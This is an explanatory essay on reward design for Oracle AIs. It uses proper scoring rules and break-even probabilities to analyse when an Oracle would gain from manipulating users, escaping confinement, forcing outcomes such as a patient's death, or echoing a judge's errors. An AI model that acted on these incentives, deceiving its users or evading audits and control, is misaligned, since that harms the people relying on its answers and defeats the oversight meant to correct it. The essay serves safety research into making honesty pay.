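# Setting an Oracle's reward so that honest answers earn nearly the maximum

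## What an Oracle is and why its reward can favour a dishonest answer

In writing on AI safety, an Oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through the answers it gives. It has no robot arms, bank account or network connection, and people decide for themselves what to do with its answers. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Part of the appeal is that people with different values can agree on what a safe Oracle would be. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early proposal, points out that libertarians, communists and Kantians would each build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but they would all agree that a safe Oracle stays confined and answers accurately.

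A confined Oracle can still influence people through its answers. The same proposal describes social engineering (persuading or tricking people to get one's way) as an Oracle's most dangerous tool. It cites role-playing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk human gatekeepers into letting him out. Each gatekeeper stood to receive ten dollars for refusing, and Yudkowsky won three of the five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they give reason to doubt that a text channel is harmless.

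An Oracle needs no malice to use that channel. A person or program assigns each answer a number, called its reward, and the working assumption is that the Oracle gives whichever answer it expects to earn the most. An honest answer states what the Oracle believes, including how unsure it is. A deviation is an answer the Oracle gives for the reward rather than because it believes the answer. A plea for release would count, and so would a sales forecast that the Oracle raises because customers will read it and buy. A deviation is covert if the Oracle intends to hide it from its users.

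The Oracle's reward depends only on the current question. When Stuart Armstrong announced his work on Oracles in a forum post, *Oracle paper*, a reader objected that an Oracle could answer every question with the same escape message until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that an Oracle with no stake in anything after the current question would have no reason to do this. Another reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well, and Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward and can, at least in theory, limit it in this way.

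A trained system might not maximise its reward. In the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered prizes for good questions to ask an Oracle, one participant rejected arguments of the form "manipulation does not raise the reward, so the model will not manipulate". He wanted arguments about which models training actually produces. That is a fair demand, and a study of rewards alone cannot meet it, though it can show whether the reward favours honesty.

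### A model in which escape always wins

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate the danger with a small model. They treat the Oracle as an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard formal model of a reward-seeking agent that consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the rewards that follow. Their version has no randomness. The Oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked a question, and it chooses one output from the list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Each ordinary output oᵢ ends the episode with some reward. The output e eventually leads to the Oracle's release, which brings the maximum reward, strictly more than any other output earns, so an Oracle that maximises reward picks e.

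An Oracle could gain reward by escaping, even though no designer would deliberately reward escape. For example, a contributor to the forum thread *Problems with counterfactual oracles* points out that a free Oracle could take over the channel that delivers its reward and give itself the highest value.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their assumptions as deliberately pessimistic. They allow the Oracle to be arbitrarily intelligent and assume that at least one releasing output, e, exists, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to look for guarantees, but it also makes the size of the rewards irrelevant. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the best ordinary output earns 0.5. The Oracle picks e, and it would still pick e if the ordinary output earned 0.9999, because e never fails. A larger reward for honesty can change the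 choice only if e might fail and failure would reduce the Oracle's reward.

### Ninety per cent against a certainty

In an example from an old forum debate, escaping earns the Oracle no reward in itself. People give the Oracle a patient's data and ask what the patient's medical condition will be. The best honest forecast is right 90% of the time. But suppose the Oracle could get out, forecast that the patient will be dead, and then kill the patient. That forecast is right 100% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the honest forecast earns 0.9 on average and the forecast of death earns 1. The Oracle chooses the forecast of death because it searches for the answer with the highest expected reward, not because it wishes the patient harm or wants to be free.

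Killing the patient is an extreme example, but milder interference would also illustrate the problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the general worry that if developers evaluate an Oracle on its predictive accuracy, it has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable.

Some participants in the forum debate thought that the example tacitly assumed a planner. They argued that a system that only predicts will report what is likely, and that somebody would have to deliberately add the ability to rank possible futures and choose outputs that lead to a better one. A pure predictor of that kind does not select answers by their consequences, so they seem right that it would never deviate. Their claim that planning must be added deliberately is much less secure, because training that repeatedly reinforces high-scoring answers may produce a model that compares candidate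 answers by expected score, even if nobody intended it. Whether an Oracle would deviate therefore depends on how that particular system arrives at its answers.

An example from the same debate shows how the incentive to manipulate depends on what the reward refers to. A very capable route-finder gets a higher reward the shorter the trip to a hamburger restaurant. If the score counts only restaurants that existed when the user asked, the route-finder gains nothing by persuading the user to build a new one. If the score counts restaurants that exist when the user arrives, persuasion might raise the score. Asking about settled facts therefore prevents one kind of manipulation, but an Oracle that cannot change what happened may still change what the person scoring it believes happened.

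### Paying for honest probabilities

Scoring answers simply as right or wrong has a second defect, even when the Oracle has no influence on events. An Oracle that is 60% sure of a "yes" and one that is 99% sure both do best by saying "yes", so users can't tell how sure the Oracle is. The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, which pays a forecaster the most in expectation when it reports its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. For any real-valued quantity F and reported number o, Armstrong and O'Rourke call the rule S(F, o) proper if setting o equal to the expected value of F maximises the expected score.

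For a yes-or-no event, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let o be the reported probability. The quadratic score is

1 − (o − x)²

A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it does not. To see why honesty is the best policy, let p be the probability that the Oracle really assigns to the event. Its expected score is

p[1 − (o − 1)²] + (1 − p)[1 − o²]

Multiplying out and collecting terms turns this into

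1 − p(1 − p) − (o − p)²

The report o appears only in the last term, which is zero when o = p and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the Oracle does best by reporting its true belief. An Oracle that is 90% sure expects a score of 0.91 if it reports 0.9, compared with 0.90 if it reports 1 and 0.75 if it reports 0.5.

The quadratic score is one of a large family of proper scoring rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex, differentiable function g. Taking g(o) = o² gives 2Fo − o², which differs from −(F − o)² only by the term F². They drop that term because the Oracle has no influence over it. Adding 1 to −(F − o)² then gives the score above.

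The derivation holds p fixed while o varies, so it assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. If announcing the forecast changes the probability of the event, then p depends on o, and the Oracle can raise its score by pushing p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the middle term, p(1 − p), and reporting accordingly. In the patient's case the honest forecast now earns 0.91 and the forced one still earns 1. Even the F² term, which looks harmless, starts to matter. Under 2Fo − o², a confident "yes" that comes true earns 1 and a confident "no" that comes true earns 0, so an Oracle with influence would have a reason to make events happen. The quadratic score gives both the same reward.

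### The design principle

The reward gap is the difference between the highest reward the Oracle could obtain by any means, including manipulation, and the expected reward of the honest answer. The principle is to set rewards so that this gap is very small and a failed deviation earns much less than an honest answer. The Oracle then gains little from a successful deviation and loses a lot from a failed one, so deviating is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds a break-even probability close to one. Both conditions matter. If a failed deviation earned as much as an honest answer, even a slim chance of success would make deviating worthwhile, however small the gap. The principle offers no protection against an output that cannot fail, such as e in the escape model.

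### Three kinds of uncertainty

It is tempting to say that uncertainty keeps an Oracle honest. Whether it does depends on what the uncertainty is about.

Outcome uncertainty is the doubt about the answer that remains even for a well-informed Oracle. Under the quadratic score, it lowers an honest Oracle's expected reward by exactly p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and just under 0.01 for an event that is 99% likely. An Oracle that can fix the outcome avoids this loss entirely, so the reward gap between fixing the outcome and answering honestly is wider when the subject of the question is less predictable.

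Doubt about whether a deviation will succeed helps the designer, because it lowers the expected reward of deviating and leaves the honest answer's reward unchanged. The reader may not fall for the argument, traders may ignore the forecast, or a colleague may spot the trick. An Oracle that is unsure of the answer can also be unsure whether manipulation will work. For example, if it cannot tell where a share price is heading, it may be no better at predicting how investors will react to its forecast. Manipulation therefore doesn't always have a higher expected reward than honesty on a question with a wide gap, but a designer would be unwise to rely on the Oracle being bad at manipulation to offset that gap.

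The judge, the person or program that gives the reward, may also be unsure or wrong about the right answer. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives this example. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI to report what it knows.) Suppose developers train an AI on a long list of true answers to imitate and false answers to avoid, but put one answer on the wrong list. The rule "tell the truth" then fails on that answer, but "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" still fits every example.

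A judge's mistakes can make a dishonest answer earn more even when the Oracle has no doubt about the outcome. If an Oracle knows the answer to every question and the judge is wrong about 5% of them, telling the truth earns 0.95 on average. Repeating the judge's opinion earns 1, if the Oracle can predict where the judge goes wrong. Giving a false answer in those cases also carries very little risk, because the judge who should catch it believes it. An Oracle that cannot tell which questions the judge has got wrong mostly cannot gain this way, but a more capable Oracle will presumably be better at telling.

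### From confinement to the size of the reward

The early literature focused more on containing and checking Oracles than on calculating their rewards. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various methods of controlling an Oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends checking a random selection of answers, chosen after the Oracle has given them, and remarks that the risk of getting caught would itself push the Oracle towards better behaviour. It does not work out how large the risk or the loss would have to be for this deterrent to work.

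Armstrong and O'Rourke looked for ways to remove the incentive, either by rewarding the Oracle only for answers that nobody reads or by confining it to a short list of safe answers. *Contest* then offered $1,000 for questions that such Oracles could answer safely and usefully. One entry, which comes close to the reward gap, proposes using a second Oracle to predict the first one's score and discarding the first one's answer if the predicted score is too far below its upper bound. The entrant argued that an Oracle's forecasts become more self-confirming as it becomes less certain. According to a later correction, this is true only to the extent that the Oracle is uncertain about things its forecast could affect and that self-confirming forecasts score higher than the alternatives. A low predicted score therefore shows only that there is room for manipulation to raise the score, and the question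 may just be hard.

Others in 2019 doubted the whole approach. A sceptic in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* complained that such designs "rely on winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence, and asked for an analysis of why manipulation happens. Another participant replied that it happens because the Oracle can learn that a manipulative output brings a high reward. The sceptic thought that this only restated the problem. Comparing the rewards goes somewhat further, because it shows how much more the Oracle could gain from dishonesty and under what conditions honesty would earn more. It does not resolve the sceptic's other worry, that designers will forget some corner case. The maximum reward includes whatever the Oracle could gain in ways nobody has thought of, so a designer who overlooks one will underestimate the gap between the maximum reward and the reward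 for honesty.

By 2022 the discussion had come to include judges who can make mistakes. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, extends a similar bargain to AIs other than Oracles. Some unintended preferences, such as a desire for reward, may take developers very few resources to satisfy, and the post argues that developers should consider satisfying them as long as they do not catch the AI behaving dangerously.

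## Calculating how sure of success a deviation must be

An Oracle can answer a question honestly and expect a reward of H. Or it can try a deviation, which earns the maximum reward M if it works and a lower reward L if it fails. Let q be the chance of success as the Oracle sees it. On average the deviation earns

qM + (1 − q)L

and it pays only if this exceeds H. Subtracting L from both sides and dividing by M − L gives the condition

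q > (H − L)/(M − L)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. When M = 1 and L = 0, an Oracle that earns H = 0.99 for honesty risks 0.99 to gain 0.01 by deviating, so it needs a better than 99% chance of success, or odds better than 99 to 1. If H = 0.75, it risks 0.75 to gain 0.25, so it needs a better than 75% chance, or odds better than 3 to 1.

### The reward after a failure

L matters as much as H. If honesty earns 0.99 but a failed deviation still earns 0.98, the break-even probability is only 50%.

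It is easy to overestimate how much reward an Oracle loses when a deviation fails. Under the quadratic score, an Oracle that is 90% sure of an event expects 0.91 if it reports 0.9 and 0.90 if it reports 1. If it reports 1 to make the event certain and the report has no effect, it loses only 0.01 on average. Deviating therefore matches honesty when the chance of success is (0.91 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 10%. Reporting 0 to prevent the event requires a 90% chance of success to break even, because that report earns only 0.10 on average if it has no effect.

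A small deviation can also be worthwhile at a low chance of success. Suppose an Oracle slightly distorts an answer, gaining 0.005 if the reader goes along with it and losing 0.001 if not. This raises its expected reward whenever the chance of success is above one in six, however close H is to the maximum. A designer who wants a single figure to cover every deviation should set M to the highest reward any deviation could bring and L to the highest expected reward any failed deviation could leave. Both choices lower the break-even probability, so the figure may understate how sure of success a deviation must be, but won't overstate it. If even one kind of failed deviation earns as much as honesty, the figure is zero.

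### Why larger rewards do not help

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the break-even probability unchanged, because the number cancels from the fraction. Adding the same amount to every reward also leaves it unchanged, because the amount cancels from each difference. For example, adding 1,000 to rewards of M = 1, H = 0.75 and L = 0 raises the honest reward to 99.975% of the maximum, but the Oracle still needs a 75% chance of success. The break-even probability depends only on the reward gap as a share of the whole range, M − L. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) likewise disregards scale and shift when comparing reward functions, because neither affects which policy (rule for choosing actions) does best.

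Adding a flat reward therefore raises the break-even probability only if the Oracle forfeits that reward when a deviation fails. Suppose honest answers average 0.75 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, and the designer gives a flat 0.99 for every answer plus one hundredth of the score. Honest answers now earn 0.9975 out of a possible 1. But a failed deviation that scores 0 still receives the flat 0.99, so the break-even probability is 0.0075/0.01, or 75%, the same as without the flat reward. If a failed deviation forfeits the flat reward, L drops to 0 and the break-even probability rises to 99.75%.

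The proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* has this second form. Developers give the AI a reward of 1 after each task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for doing the task well. The protection this gives depends on how often they catch a failed attempt, which audits would have to determine.

### Conditions for the rule

The reward needs a cap. If a successful Oracle could set its own reward to 1,000, then with H = 0.99 and L = 0 the break-even probability would fall to about 0.1%. Writing a cap into the reward program doesn't help if a successful Oracle could rewrite the program. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for paying misaligned AIs to cooperate, gives an extreme example. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would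 have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

The Oracle must also care only about its reward for the current question. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that if an Oracle cared about later rewards, then even when confined to a list of safe answers, it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

A longer horizon can also lower the break-even probability. Suppose the Oracle adds up its reward over N questions, a successful deviation brings the maximum on all of them, and a failed one costs it only the current question. The possible gain is then N(M − H), the possible loss is still H − L, and the break-even probability becomes

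(H − L)/[(H − L) + N(M − H)]

With M = 1, H = 0.99 and L = 0, the required probability of success is 99% for one question, about 50% for a hundred and 9% for a thousand. It would stay at 99% if the Oracle also lost its reward on every later question after a failure, but designers can impose that loss only if they notice the failure.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this sort of short-sightedness as "quite likely necessary" for a safe Oracle, but it may not be enough. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an Oracle that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar Oracles have already done. If it gave an escape message, it would think it more likely that an earlier Oracle had escaped and would free it before its own episode ended. It is unclear whether a capable Oracle would reason this way, but limiting its reward to the current question would not rule it out.

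The calculation also leaves out anything the Oracle wants besides reward. Suppose a successful deviation would bring it, in addition to the reward, something worth 1 on the same scale, such as influence over a later event. With M = 1, H = 0.99 and L = 0, the break-even probability falls to 0.99/2, or just under 50%. Forethought raises this worry about rewarding AIs with "points", a score that developers control, because an AI that cares about points might also care about something else that could motivate a takeover. Whether trained models pursue reward at all is an empirical question.

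Finally, the Oracle itself must doubt that it would succeed, because q is its own estimate. An Oracle that puts its chances at 99.5% will deviate at H = 0.99 even if its true chances are 20%. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes overconfidence as a plausible problem in present-day AIs. It also notes that an AI may not trust its developers to deliver the reward, in which case the threshold of 0.99 is multiplied by the AI's confidence that they will. At 90% confidence, the threshold falls to about 89%.

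### Risk-averse and risk-seeking Oracles

So far the Oracle has cared only about its average reward. A risk-averse agent, as Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* defines it, prefers a high chance of a decent outcome to a lower chance of a better one. In the usual model, such an agent maximises the average of some function u of the reward, where u rises more slowly as the reward grows. For a risk-seeking agent, u rises faster and faster. If the honest reward is certain, the break-even probability becomes

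[u(H) − u(L)]/[u(M) − u(L)]

The figures below illustrate this for M = 1 and L = 0, using the square root of the reward to represent risk aversion and the square of the reward to represent risk-seeking.

| Certain honest reward | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

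A small reward gap makes moderate differences in risk attitude nearly irrelevant, which is a good reason to aim for one.

Risk aversion helps less when the reward for honesty is also uncertain. Suppose an Oracle is 75% sure of a yes-or-no answer and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Honesty and deviation then have the same two possible rewards, so any agent that prefers 1 to 0 will choose the one more likely to earn 1. The break-even probability is therefore 75%, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

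Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about money and other resources. In its main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off near 1 as w grows and so acts as a cap. If the AI has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and puts only a 51% chance on people keeping their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use the same degree of risk aversion and calculate that such an agent would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38.

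For this kind of agent, adding a constant to every reward still doesn't change the break-even probability, but multiplying every reward by a constant does. If its reward were in these dollars, the break-even probability would be about 75% for a guaranteed 0.75 out of 1, 83% for a guaranteed 75 out of 100, and more than 99.9% for a guaranteed 750 out of 1,000.

An AI can be too risk-averse. In Forethought's example, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in the example cooperates, but one ten times as risk-averse would steal. For an Oracle, the equivalent of the theft would be a small covert deviation that almost never fails.

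Designers may not get the risk attitude they want, either. Dhoot and colleagues trained four language models on a written description of a risk-averse character. After training, the two Gemma models behaved almost as they did when the description was in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* finds that ending an agent's run when it exhausts its resources can make it risk-seeking or risk-averse. An Oracle could be in a similar position if its developers kept only models that scored above 0.995. An honest 0.99 would then be worth nothing to an Oracle that wanted developers to keep it, and any chance of success would make a deviation worthwhile.

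A designer who doesn't know the function u can try to find the break-even point directly. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests offering an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome the other 1% of the time. The developers adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. That payment is an honest reward with a break-even probability of 99%, which already accounts for the AI's attitude to risk. But an AI may treat an announced lottery differently from doubts about its own abilities.

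### Gains that carry no risk

The main objection to this approach is that a maximiser will take any riskless gain, however small. A person who already earns 99% of the top salary might not bother to cheat for the last 1%, but a maximiser would if there were no risk. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Although its utility is capped at 1, the AI will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink.

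The objection is correct, and rearranging the break-even condition shows how far it reaches. Let c be any reward that a deviation costs the Oracle whether or not it succeeds. Honesty wins only if

(1 − q)(M − L) + c > M − H

The left side is the expected loss from failure plus the certain cost, and the right side is the reward gap. Suppose the gap is 0.01 and the range is 1. With no certain cost, the chance of failure has to exceed 1% to make a deviation unattractive. With a certain cost of 0.005, it has to exceed 0.5%. A certain cost of 0.02 makes a deviation unattractive even if it cannot fail. For an Oracle that cares only about reward, effort counts as a cost only if it lowers that reward, for example through a penalty for computing time.

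Risk aversion doesn't protect against an output that never fails, such as the escape in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, because even the most cautious agent prefers a guaranteed score of 1 to a guaranteed 0.99. Replacing the maximiser with an Oracle that accepts any answer with an expected score of at least 0.95 doesn't help much either. Arbital notes that such rules permit mild solutions without excluding extreme ones, so the Oracle could either give the honest answer or escape.

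The protection therefore applies to Oracles that can try to manipulate people but have real doubts about succeeding. Forethought expects such AIs to arrive before ones that are nearly certain of winning. The doubtful ones might suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test, or that monitors are watching. Such doubts seem plausible for a dramatic escape, but less so for a slightly slanted forecast, which the Oracle may be fairly sure nobody will notice.

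### When a small error in the reward matters

A reward can also be almost right and still produce very different behaviour. Marklund and colleagues construct an example with three states, described here with illustrative numbers. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0 per step, and each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time. After leaving, it passes through an intermediate state that earns −1, reaches a goal that earns 100, and returns to the start. The best policy is to keep making the trip, which earns about 0.97 per step on average.

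Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps making the trip to the goal averages about 1. The agent therefore stays, and earns −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

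The proof covers only the three-state example, but the problem is expected elsewhere when two conditions hold. Some states must offer a high reward that the agent cannot collect often. Others must lead to high rewards and be easy to revisit, while giving rewards well below the average themselves. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human choices stalled at the top of the ladder.

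This mechanism could affect an Oracle that collects reward throughout a conversation, but it should not affect one whose reward ends with a single answer, because that Oracle cannot earn more by prolonging the conversation. For example, designers might reward signs of trust at every turn, because people who trust an Oracle use its answers. The Oracle might then earn the most reward by keeping the user talking and never answering.

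On a single question, a small error changes the Oracle's choice only if honesty and deviation already had similar expected rewards. With M = 1, H = 0.99 and L = 0 again, a deviation with a 98% chance of success earns 0.98 on average, so an accidental bonus of 0.02 for sounding confident would make it earn more than honesty. If the chance of success were 50%, the bonus would have to exceed 0.49.

The switch from honesty to deviation can be sudden. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents trained on nine deliberately flawed rewards. Five of the nine led to poor performance on the true reward, and four produced an abrupt change in behaviour as the models became more capable. Because the researchers chose the flaws, five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary mistakes do harm. The break-even rule gives a reason to expect sudden changes in an Oracle too. If a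 reward-maximising Oracle had a break-even probability of 99%, and getting better at manipulation raised its chance of success from 98% to 99.5%, it would go from complete honesty to deviating at every opportunity.

### What a designer has to estimate

- **The maximum reward, M.** This includes rewards the Oracle could obtain in ways the designer never intended. Without a ceiling on M, the rule gives no protection to a risk-neutral Oracle.
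- **The expected honest reward, H.** The designer needs a separate figure for each kind of question, because outcome uncertainty lowers H by different amounts.
- **The reward after a failed deviation, L.** The safe choice is the highest expected value across all deviations, including failures that nobody notices.
- **The chance of success, q.** What counts is the highest chance the Oracle might assign to any deviation, with an allowance for overconfidence.
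- **The certain cost of deviating, c.** This is zero unless something reliably reduces the Oracle's reward for deviating.
- **The Oracle's other interests.** These include rewards on later questions and anything it values besides reward.
- **Its attitude to risk.** This matters most when the reward gap is wide.

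## Measuring what outcome uncertainty costs and choosing a scoring rule

The reward an Oracle earns for an honest forecast depends on how uncertain it remains about the answer and on the scoring rule that turns the forecast into a reward. Designers can choose any scoring rule, but they can influence the uncertainty only through the questions they ask. Some rules give nearly the maximum reward even when the honest answer is "fifty-fifty", but they give almost no extra reward for knowing the answer.

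### The curve behind every proper scoring rule

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a bowl. Call the curve G and its slope G′. In the form that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, an Oracle that reports the probability o receives

G(o) + (1 − o)G′(o) if the event happens, and

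G(o) − oG′(o) if it does not.

The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the result to McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971.

The formulas are easier to follow as a picture. Draw G above the probabilities from 0 to 1, and draw the line that touches it at the reported probability o. The height of that line at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it does not. An Oracle that really believes p expects a weighted average of the two, which is the height of the same line at p:

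G(o) + (p − o)G′(o)

If the report is honest, o equals p and the expected reward is G(p). The line for any other report lies below the curve at p or touches it, so a misreport cannot earn more in expectation. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the vertical distance between the curve and the line as the amount an expert expects to lose by lying.

For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and the slope is 2p − 1. At p = 0.9 the curve has height 0.91 and slope 0.8, so the tangent line reaches 0.99 at p = 1 and 0.19 at p = 0. These are the rewards calculated earlier for a report of 0.9.

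G is bowl-shaped, and if a rule is strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best report, G has no straight stretches. Between 0 and 1 it lies below the line joining its two ends, and so below the higher end. G's value at that end is the reward for a certain, correct forecast, which an Oracle could collect if it could fix the outcome. Every strictly proper rule therefore leaves a reward gap on an uncertain question.

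The two ends can be at different heights, as the earlier example of 2Fo − o² showed. Designers can level them by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome, which does not change the best report as long as the forecast does not influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens to Oracles when it does not hold, which the next section covers.

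### The size of the gap

Under the logarithmic score, the other well-known strictly proper rule, the Oracle's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. The maximum reward is 0, for a correct report of 100%. An honest Oracle's expected reward is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the gap between the two is the entropy of the forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. At p = 0.9, the gap is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325.

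| Probability of the likelier answer | Honest quadratic reward | Quadratic gap | Logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The two gap columns are on different scales. The quadratic score runs from 0 to 1, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit, because an Oracle that assigns an event zero probability scores minus infinity if the event happens.

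The Oracle can avoid the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a failed deviation by reporting slightly less than certainty. Under the quadratic score, the Oracle that was 90% sure of an event broke even if its attempt to make the event certain had only a 10% chance of working. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0.999 earns −0.001 if the attempt works and −0.692 on average if it has no effect, compared with −0.325 for honesty. The Oracle then breaks even at about a 53% chance of success, which is a real improvement on 10% but far from the 100% that an infinite penalty would require. Rewards in a working system also have to be finite. If designers accept only reports between 0.001 and 0.999, the lowest reward is −6.9.

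The gap grows with the number of possible answers. When the score runs from 0 to 1, the quadratic gap for several outcomes is half of 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). Two equally likely answers give 0.25, as in the table, and ten give 0.45. If the Oracle reports a number instead, and both the report and the true value are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the quadratic gap is the variance of the Oracle's belief. A sales forecast with a standard deviation of 100 units on a scale of 1,000 has a gap of 0.01. Stretching the scale to 10,000 units reduces the gap to 0.0001, but it also divides the penalty for any given error by 100.

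### Temptation and the reward for knowledge

That side effect is unavoidable. If a rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, G has the same height M at both ends, and a report of 50% earns G(0.5) whatever happens. An Oracle that reports 50% therefore falls M − G(0.5) short of the maximum, whether it honestly has no idea or knows the answer and withholds it. Under the quadratic score, this shortfall is 0.25. If designers shrink it to 0.01 for an Oracle that is honestly uncertain, an Oracle that knows the answer also loses only 0.01 by reporting 50%.

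The same relation holds at other probabilities. Suppose an Oracle believes p and can investigate until it knows the answer. It expects a reward of G(p) without investigating and M after investigating, whatever the answer is, so investigating raises its expected reward by M − G(p), which is the reward gap. Investigating and forcing the outcome both take the Oracle from doubt to certainty, so a reward based only on the forecast and the outcome gives it the same incentive to do either.

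Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, measure the incentive to learn as the average value of G after learning minus its value before. They point out that high scores alone would be a useless objective, because a designer could take any bounded rule, shrink it towards zero and add a constant just below the upper limit. Forecasters would then score near the maximum but have almost no reason to learn anything.

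For instance, a reward of 0.96 plus 0.04 times the quadratic score gives an honest Oracle at least 0.99 on average. But suppose the designers deduct 0.02 from the reward for the computing time needed to work out the answer to a fifty-fifty question. Before that deduction, finding the answer raises the expected reward by 0.25 under the plain quadratic score but by only 0.01 under the flattened rule. The Oracle therefore does the work under the plain score and just reports 50% under the flattened one. Flattening also doesn't raise the break-even probability unless a failed deviation forfeits the 0.96, which requires audits.

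Extra reward for hard questions does not help either. If designers add 0.25 to every reward on a fifty-fifty question, an honest Oracle earns 1, but one that forces the outcome earns 1.25. If they then cap the total at 1, a report of 50% earns the cap whatever happens. An Oracle that has become 70% sure would expect only 0.93 for reporting 70%, so it would do better to keep reporting 50%. Capping the total across several questions can cause a similar problem. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), cutting off a sum of proper scores at a fixed budget may leave a rule that is no longer proper.

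Meteorologists adjust for difficulty with "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They report that, for yes-or-no events, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

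### Rules designed to reward effort

Economists and computer scientists have mostly worked on the opposite problem, making the reward for knowledge as large as possible within a fixed range. Li and colleagues studied it with peer grading in mind, where students predict the marks that teaching staff would give. They prove that the best curve for a single event or quantity is V-shaped, with its tip at the forecaster's initial estimate.

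Under one V-shaped rule, designed for an initial estimate of 50%, the Oracle names the outcome it considers more likely and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Learning the answer is then worth 0.5, twice as much as under the quadratic score, and Li and colleagues show that no rule with rewards between 0 and 1 can make it worth more. The ratio is larger for weak evidence. Evidence that moves the Oracle from 50% to either 40% or 60% is worth 0.1 under the V-shaped rule and 0.01 under the quadratic one.

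The reward gap grows along with the incentive. An Oracle that is 70% sure expects 0.70 under the V-shaped rule, compared with 0.79 under the quadratic score, and one that is 50% sure expects 0.50 instead of 0.75. This makes the V-shaped rule among the worst for keeping an Oracle's temptation small, even though it is the best for getting a forecaster to work. It also gives the Oracle no reason to reveal more than which outcome it thinks is more likely.

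The V-shaped rule does not always produce the most effort. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that when a forecaster learns over time, the rule that produces the most effort may need to do more than reward a correct guess. And a designer who does not know the forecaster's initial estimate cannot know where to put the tip of the V. Li and colleagues show that in this case the quadratic score achieves at least 1/32 of the best guarantee any rule can give. That guarantee is weak, but it is a reason to use the quadratic score as a default.

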